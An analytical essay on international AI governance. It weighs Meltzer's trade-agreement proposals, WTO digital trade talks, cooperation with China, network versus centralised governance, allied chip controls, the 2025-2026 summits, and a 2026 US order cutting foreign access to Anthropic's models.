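The rush to finish the standards has made them harder to scrutinize. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC says it will skip the formal vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and leave any comments from that consultation for the next version. It calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and the consultation remains open to everyone with an interest.

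The Forum's 2021 recommendations would answer part of the criticism. Governments would develop international standards step by step (R11) and fund wider participation in the bodies that write them (R14). Meltzer would add open procedures and a duty to give reasons at home. These steps would give more people a say, but they would not determine which decisions belong in a standard. Governments could leave methods of measuring bias to experts and set limits on acceptable bias in law.

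### What the paper leaves out

Meltzer does not cover AI alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend), the prospect of superhuman AI, or national security and related cybersecurity problems. He thinks the G7 and the Trade and Technology Council may not be well suited to these subjects.

Governments have since become much more concerned about them. Trade agreements usually have security exceptions, so they would probably have offered little recourse to a country whose companies lost access to Anthropic's models under the American export controls of June 2026. Meltzer's proposals could help governments compare how developers test their models, but they offer no way to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

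### Digital trade rules since 2023

On 25 October 2023, the month before Meltzer's paper was published, the United States withdrew its demands for WTO rules protecting cross-border data flows and source code. Lawder's *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (2023) reported that the government wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, described immediate objections from congressional leaders and industry groups. Meltzer's paper still presented such rules as a possible result of the WTO talks.

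The talks eventually produced a more modest agreement. In March 2026, 66 WTO members decided to go ahead with it among themselves, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), covers topics including electronic signatures, paperless customs and consumer protection, and it bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. It has no rules on source code or AI, and it excludes government procurement. The provision closest to Meltzer's proposals is an article on cybersecurity, under which governments "endeavour" to use risk-based approaches and standards developed by consensus. The agreement needs 45 acceptances to enter into force.

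Six of the Forum's seven governments are among the participants. The exception is the United States (Kanth, 2026, *MC14*), even though the first Trump administration pushed for the talks in 2017. The United States could still make AI commitments in bilateral agreements, but these would not give developers common rules across the seven markets.

The source-code clause has survived in other trade agreements. In May 2025 the EU signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore. That month EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that the source-code bans in the EU's digital trade agreements could obstruct enforcement of the AI Act, despite exceptions for public authorities. The risk depends on how broadly governments and dispute panels read those exceptions, a point on which Irion and Sanchez-Graells disagree.

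## Whether democracies should cooperate among themselves or through wider bodies

A trade agreement binds only the governments that sign it, so Meltzer's proposal depends on which countries take part. The Forum has proposed that a small group of like-minded governments start and then bring in others. At first, this leaves out both China, the main rival to the United States in AI, and most developing countries, which will mainly use AI that others have built.

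### China in standards bodies and laboratories

In 2021, Kerry and colleagues saw China both as a reason for democracies to cooperate and as a country they would have to work with. They wanted shared prohibitions (R5) to provide a "collective counterpoint" to China's authoritarian uses of AI. They also wanted Chinese experts to take part in the bodies that write international standards (R12), because they feared the world might otherwise end up with two sets of standards, one centred on China and one on the West.

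Security officials were alarmed by Chinese activity in these bodies, while industry participants were less worried. Some Chinese participants had reportedly made useful contributions, and Chinese proposals that lacked technical credibility had not progressed in the main bodies working on AI. The authors admit that some of this evidence is anecdotal.

Under R12, governments would encourage China to participate in standards bodies but would also agree on consequences, including trade measures, for using that participation to slow or stall the work. Encouraging participation is the easier part to defend, because under the WTO criteria that Meltzer uses, a body that excluded China could not produce an international standard. The plan for consequences is vaguer. Standards bodies work by consensus, so any member may object to a draft, and Kerry and colleagues do not explain how governments would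 tell a tactical objection from a sincere one.

In January 2023, Brookings published *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* by Kerry, Meltzer and the China specialist Matt Sheehan. They traced the history of Chinese AI, mapped its foreign ties through universities, conferences, joint papers and company laboratories, and weighed the benefits of those ties against the economic, ethical and strategic risks. China and the United States were each other's largest research partner, and China was a major partner of the other six governments in the Forum. Kerry, Meltzer and Sheehan concluded that democracies should "rebalance" research cooperation with China according to risk, which would often mean continuing it.

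Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023) describes the practical advice. Researchers would ask whether a joint project gave their Chinese partners anything beyond what was in the published paper, such as engineering know-how or private data. If so, they would consider the partners' military ties and whether the Chinese state could use the results to suppress dissent. Conferences would stay open, and American companies could keep their laboratories in China, because knowledge now often flows from those laboratories to the United States. More controversially, universities would consider screening out "high risk students", such as members of the Chinese Communist Party, though membership is a crude test because the party has nearly 100 million members.

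The authors wanted democracies to act together because Chinese researchers could respond to American restrictions by working more with Europeans. But democracies that disapprove of China's surveillance can still have different interests in Chinese research. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, welcomed the paper's emphasis on international alignment but called it "US-centric". He thought investing in its own technology would be a more effective way for Europe to avoid depending on China's.

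For safety research, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests narrower criteria: whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. By these criteria, it would be safer for American and Chinese researchers to agree on a format for reporting accidents than to search together for ways to make a model help with weapons.

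### A network instead of a central authority

By 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the leaders of OpenAI had called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) considered such plans premature. They preferred a "network of networks", in which the G7, the OECD, standards bodies and government safety institutes divide the work and build on each other's results.

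One of their reasons is speed. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process within months of ChatGPT's release, and it produced the G7 code of conduct before the end of 2023. The OECD then designed a system for companies to report how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports it. Negotiators from every country would have struggled to move as fast.

Another reason is that if one forum stalls, the others can continue. When several try to solve the same problem, governments can also see which attempt works best.

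Different problems also need different coalitions. Limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, while bringing AI to poorer countries requires development banks, companies and many more governments. The authors doubt that the UN could manage all of this. In 2024, the General Assembly declined to support a proposed fund for AI in developing countries, which the UN Secretariat would have managed.

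Kerry and colleagues compare their network to the internet, which has no central government. When one route fails, data can take another, and a loose group of technical organisations maintains the common protocols. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises much broader policy questions than moving data does, that the internet has magnified the spread of harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to it later.

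These failures weaken the analogy more than the paper acknowledges. Engineers could repair the internet while people used it, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded copies. The paper mentions that AI for discovering drugs could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

Redundancy makes the internet more reliable because a message needs only one open route to arrive. Adding forums for AI cooperation similarly helps ideas spread, but it may still leave a country that does not require safety tests, and a developer who wants to avoid them needs only one. The internet's technical rules are also largely self-enforcing, because a computer that ignores the common protocols cannot exchange data with the others, whereas a company can ignore a voluntary code of conduct and keep selling its model.

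The authors also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that the benefits of a network grow with the square of its membership. Seven governments form 21 pairs, and 193 form 18,528. Each pair can share information, but somebody has to maintain the relationship. Large foreign ministries can send experts to the G7, the OECD, the UN and ISO, while a small country may have to choose one.

### The case for a central body

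Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, start from the fact that people almost anywhere can use many advanced models online or download them. Harm from these models can also cross borders, for example if someone uses AI to design a pathogen in one country and releases it in another. If each government regulates alone, some will do too little and the others will adopt rules that don't fit together. Many countries have no meaningful say in the result, although all of them have a stake in it.

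Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards with national regulators and certify countries instead of companies. A country that had good laws but never enforced them could be denied certification. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

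The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. Governments are usually tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this proposal a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets.

Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its authorities do not meet them. The paper cites research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims, which also supports Meltzer's interest in trade agreements.

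Their proposal offers something to countries at different stages of development. National regulators would deal with the companies, so countries with leading developers would not have to open those companies to international inspectors who might pass on secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them and would get help obtaining safe AI.

Trager and colleagues' proposal is closer to the Forum's position than the word "central" suggests. They would also build on the G7 and the OECD, and they accept that a small group may have to start. But their group would eventually have a body that could declare a country's regulation inadequate and impose a penalty, whereas the Forum's network has no such body or penalty.

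The difficulty is what to do when a powerful country refuses to join. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If the United States stayed out, European and Japanese companies could hardly stop buying everything that American AI had helped to make. A threat to cut off trade would work best on countries that need others' markets and chips, and least on the United States and China, which build most of the advanced models. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which AI model had helped to design a product such as a pump.

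Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed both sides in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, and it could stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum suited them. It could also be slow and brittle, and it might have to weaken its rules to persuade enough countries to join. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. That is a good reason to test an institution on a narrow subject first, such as reporting serious incidents, but not to rely on networks permanently.

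### Allied control of chips

The United States and its allies might not need a universal organisation if they could use their control of the chip supply. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that they regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use controls on chips to prevent countries outside the group from undercutting the safety rules. The title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

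Chips are a good point of control because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan leads in manufacturing them, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Unlike export controls alone, O'Keefe's plan also offers other countries something in return for accepting the rules.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a version of allied control with its "AI diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had earlier described the general approach as a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI within a small club. But the rule sorted countries mainly by their relations with the United States, while O'Keefe's bargain would depend on how they regulated AI. The Trump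 administration revoked the rule in May 2025.

Chip controls can also encourage other countries to find alternatives. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones on some tests despite American restrictions on chips. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 percent, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues cite in their report on sovereignty. A government that cannot buy enough chips to train a model may still be able to download one. The controls can slow the training of new models, but they give the allies much less influence over countries that only want to use AI.

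### The summits and groupings of 2025 and 2026

Governments have since tried several kinds of membership, from the whole UN to small groups of allies.

| Grouping | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | All 193 member states | Discussion, with a second session in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 signatories, led by China | Agreement to found an organisation, probably based in Shanghai |
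| Pax Silica (begun December 2025) | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Promises on testing and incident alerts |

The UN meeting in Geneva was the first international AI forum to bring all member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. Several participants in the Forum's July dialogue viewed it fairly positively, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the rules. But the UN has so far authorised only one more session. The chairs of its scientific panel declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

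The consultations before the meeting also showed that governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. This is a problem for supporters of a central safety regulator, because a UN body that reflected its members' priorities might concentrate on access to AI. That would be a legitimate aim, but Trager and colleagues designed their organisation to regulate safety.

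China's organisation could appeal to the same governments. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. The United States' competing initiative is Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June 2026. Pax Silica is meant to secure supplies rather than align AI laws, and its members include Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy.

The G7 had been the Forum's best example of a small group that works. In May 2026 its members updated the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, but the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The framework continues anyway, which partly supports the claim that networks can survive a setback. But companies report voluntarily, and they have less reason to do so if leaders lose interest. The leaders did call for advanced economies to replace isolated national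 rules on protecting children with a harmonised, interoperable framework, which is close to what the Forum wanted in 2021 but covers only one subject.

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

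The experience of these two years gives little support to either side. The UN has a broad membership but has secured no commitments on safety. Smaller groups can agree faster, but their agreements are voluntary, and the Paris Call lacks the two countries that matter most.

### The order to cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the Trump administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with no exception for allies. Anthropic withdrew both models. According to Lawfare's analysis of American model licensing, the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

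On the day the models returned, Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order "brands allies as adversaries". He compared it to the revelations about American surveillance in 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later added safeguards and published more about its surveillance, but European distrust lasted. Kerry expected the Anthropic order to do similar damage even if it was brief, and to undermine the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad.

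A government can have good reasons to delay the release of a dangerous model. Kerry wants Congress to create a proper process for reviewing such models, but he objects to a government acting without warning. He wants the United States to review the most advanced models with its G7 partners and the international network of safety institutes. This would give allies a role in the decision, though the government with authority over the developer could still overrule them.

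The order also showed that the 2021 recommendations offered no protection if one of the seven governments stopped a company from selling abroad at all.

### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues had addressed this kind of dependence four months earlier. They define AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and consider complete self-sufficiency impossible for almost every country. AI depends on a "stack" of minerals, energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications, and a shortage in one layer affects the rest. Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips but makes only 9 percent. Even the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on imports for critical minerals. China comes closest to controlling every layer.

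Under their alternative, managed interdependence, a government should first ask four questions about each layer: whether a disruption there would delay everything else, whether the government could improve its position within about three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether it could reduce the risk of relying on foreign ones. A country without chip factories probably could not build a competitive one in that time. But it could sign contracts with several cloud providers, require systems that let it move its data between them, and adapt an open model to its own language.

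The advice to the EU is to concentrate its computing centres where energy is cheap instead of spreading them across all its members, and to use foreign technology where it is the best available. The United States should offer other countries the parts of the "American AI stack" they need, because few can use all of it and many already worry about relying on it.

Some of this continues work from 2021, when Kerry and colleagues wrote in their summary that no country could "go it alone" and warned that digital sovereignty policies could restrict trade and data. International standards also remain important. In 2021 they were mainly supposed to let a developer sell one product in several countries, and now they should also let a country replace one supplier with another.

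In the new report, however, Tanner and colleagues call for less cooperation on regulation than the Forum did in 2021. They treat regulation as one of many parts of the stack and recommend international coordination "where feasible", whereas the Forum had asked seven governments to consult one another before adopting AI rules. The choice of partners has also changed. Tanner and colleagues cite joint ventures to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as an example of how American exports can promote interdependence. Neither country is a democracy, and the case for working with them is based on capital, energy and markets rather than the shared political principles that the Forum gave as a reason for cooperation.
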